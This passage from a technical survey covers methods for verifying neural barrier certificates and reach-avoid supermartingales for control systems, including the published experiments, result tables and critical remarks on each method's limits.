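For a neural network, the verifier can bound B with the same kind of linear bounds that others use for policy networks. The third condition is harder, since it multiplies the network's gradient by the dynamics. The gradient is itself a product, with one matrix for each layer. Vertovec and colleagues replace each product with a linear bound called a McCormick relaxation. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, so

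ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is too low by (a − a₀)(b − b₀), which is at most the product of the widths of the two ranges. Splitting helps because halving both ranges cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. For the dynamics, the method uses a linear approximation plus a bound on its error.

The cells are simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear bound takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the bounds prove the condition, the simplex needs no further checking. If they prove a violation, the candidate is invalid. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the simplex across its longest edge and checks the pieces.

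Vertovec and colleagues tested six networks. Four of the systems had two variables, a drone avoiding an obstacle had three, and a cart-pole had four. They used dReal, an SMT solver, for comparison.

| Units per layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
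| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 min | no comparison |

The method proved the conditions over the whole modelled range for all six. Networks of the same size needed between 1,432 and 3 million regions, so the difficulty depends heavily on the system. Most splitting occurred where B or the bound on its rate of change was close to zero.

The edge of the modelled range can weaken the guarantee, as it can for a grid in UPPAAL Coshy. In one of the two-variable systems, the second variable changes at a rate of −x₂² + u, where the control u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Once x₂ is below about −0.71, no control can stop it from falling below −2, where the range ends. The published conditions require B to be negative in the obstacle but not at the edge of the range. If the certified region reaches the lower edge, the guarantee lasts only until the system leaves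 the range. The same problem may arise with the cart-pole, because its safety property restricts only the cart's position, while the model covers pole angles only up to 30 degrees.

### Making the proof part of the training

Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine learning and verification by computing the loss from whole sets of states instead of samples. For the unsafe set, the method computes an interval that contains every value the network B can take there. If y is the lower end of this interval and ε is a small positive number, the loss is max(0, −y + ε), which is zero only if B is positive on the entire set.

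For the third condition, the method first finds the zero level, which moves whenever training changes the network. It repeatedly splits the state space and discards the parts where B cannot be zero. It then bounds B's rate of change on each remaining part. These parts are zonotopes, which have parallel opposite sides like a box, except that the sides can be slanted. Once the total loss is zero, all three conditions are proved to hold everywhere and training ends.

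The researchers tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine variables and trained ten randomly initialised networks for each. All runs produced a valid certificate. The table shows the average times for six of the systems.

| System | Dynamics | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo (4D) | linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% |
| Peruffo (8D) | linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% |
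| Darboux | polynomial | 2 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s | 90% |
| Lyapunov | polynomial | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 100% |
| Exponential | nonpolynomial | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% |
| Ratschan (9D) | nonpolynomial | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 100% |

FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although the paper describes it as consistently slower. The dynamics affected running time more than the number of variables did. For example, the two-variable Exponential system took 17 times as long as the nine-variable system.

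None of the 13 systems contains a policy trained by reinforcement learning. To verify such a policy, an engineer would have to include its network in f, and the method would have to bound that network too.

### Why a failed search proves little

No one chooses a grid for these methods, but someone still chooses the form of the function. Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the network and the settings for enclosing the zero level:

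| Network | Peruffo (4D) | Lyapunov | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| one linear layer | 100% | 20–60% | 0% |
| one nonlinear layer | 40–90% | 0–100% | 0–60% |
| two nonlinear layers | 30–50% | 0–80% | 0–90% |

Each range gives the lowest and highest success rates over four settings. Other runs found certificates for all three systems, so the systems are safe and the failures came from the network, the settings or the random initial weights. The simplest network could not represent a certificate for the Exponential system, but it succeeded every time on a linear system where the larger networks often failed. The perfect record in the main comparison came from networks the researchers had selected for each system.

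Fixed formulas have the same limitation. Vertovec and colleagues mention that one standard method reportedly finds no polynomial certificate of degree below six for the Darboux system. They also describe learning a candidate as "somewhat heuristic". They first train the network to tell safe samples from unsafe ones, then add the third condition, with margins and weights that need tuning.

### Certificates for random systems

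If random disturbances can push a system across any boundary, the third condition is too strict. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore certify a probability. They want the system to reach a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with a probability of at least p. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

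- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target set, wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. A gambler who starts with 1 coin, never goes into debt and plays only unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever holding 10 coins, because otherwise the expected fortune would exceed 1. Likewise, V starts at no more than 1 and reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. V also cannot be negative, so it cannot keep falling by ε on average forever, and a run that stays below 1/(1 − p) must eventually reach the target.

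Suppose a robot starts at position 1, with a charging station at 0 and a drop at 5. Each step takes it one position towards the station with a probability of 80% and one position away with a probability of 20%. Several functions satisfy the conditions, but they prove different probabilities of reaching the station:

| V(x) | Expected value after one step | Value at the drop | Certified probability |
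|---|---|---|---|
| x | V(x) − 0.6 | 5 | 80% |
| 2^(x − 1) | 0.8 · V(x) | 16 | 93.8% |
| 3^(x − 1) | 0.87 · V(x) | 81 | 98.8% |

The true probability is 99.7%. A low certified probability can therefore come from a poor choice of V and not from a dangerous robot.

Žikelić and colleagues train the policy and V together. The verifier checks the last condition on a grid. At each grid point, V must fall by more than τK on average, where τ is the grid's mesh size and K combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and V. This margin ensures that V also falls on average at the states between grid points. If the check fails, the verifier returns counterexamples and refines the grid.

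The tasks were a two-variable system with limited control, a pendulum with random disturbances, and an agent that must avoid two obstacles. In a second experiment, the researchers started from policies that had only 20 iterations of initial training instead of 100. They first kept each policy fixed and learned only V, then let the learner change both V and the policy.

| Task | Well-trained policy, both learned | Briefly trained policy, only V learned | Briefly trained policy, both learned |
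|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 93.3% | failed | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | failed | failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

These certified lower bounds hold for every initial state and unlimited time, whereas Bacci and Parker's bounds covered at most 20 steps. The method needs a model of the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances. When it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", so the failures do not prove that the fixed policies were unsafe.

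The work extends *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), which used a similar function to prove that a system stabilizes but did not consider unsafe states. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) trains such functions on sample points and uses an SMT solver instead of a grid to check every state.

### High probabilities and steep functions

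A certified probability of 99.9999% requires V to rise from 1 in the initial states to a million in the unsafe ones. If these states are 1 unit apart, the Lipschitz constant of V is at least 999,999, and the margin τK is very large unless the grid is very fine. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training the network to represent the logarithm of V. The network's output then has to rise only from 0 to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. In the robot example, 3^(x − 1) becomes the straight line 1.1(x − 1).

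The last condition becomes

ln E[exp(V(x′))] ≤ V(x) − ε,

where V now stands for the logarithmic function and x′ for the next state. In a numerical example for a probability of 99.99%, the new check works with a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. In two dimensions, this means over 3,600 times fewer cells.

Badings and colleagues also compute tighter bounds on Lipschitz constants. The usual bound multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer, even if no single input produces all of them. Their method gives less weight to units that have little effect on later layers. For a small example network, this and a second improvement lower the bound from 10 to 4.

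Their verifier also distinguishes between two reasons for a failed check. If the condition is false at the grid point itself, a finer grid cannot help, so the verifier gives the point to the learner as a counterexample. If the condition holds there but not by the required margin, the verifier splits the cell, using smaller pieces where the shortfall is larger. With these changes, Badings and colleagues verified probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

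### Barriers fitted to sampled runs

Without a model of the dynamics, a verifier cannot check these conditions in every state. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) fits barriers to recorded runs instead. A variational autoencoder compresses images of the system into short codes, and each barrier is a linear function of the code. One barrier encloses a cautious estimate of the safe region, and the other encloses a more generous one. With 1,000 runs and a stated confidence parameter of 0.001, the paper gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run violates the safety constraint.

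The safety of states between the two barriers is uncertain. The researchers continued training from initial states that tend to lead there, then computed the bounds again. They compared this with ordinary training for the same number of additional episodes, using CartPole and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

| Task | Bounds before | After targeted training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
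| Ant | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |
| CartPole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |

Targeted training narrowed the bounds considerably, but an upper bound of 18% still allows almost one Ant run in five to violate the constraint. Prashant and Easwaran's short formula for the bounds also appears too optimistic. For a barrier with one parameter and no observed violations, it gives a bound of zero after any number of runs, whereas the theorem they derive it from gives about 0.7% after 1,000 runs.

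The method assumes that all initial states are safe and that runs after deployment follow the same distribution as those in training. A verified certificate covers every initial state, however rarely the system starts there.
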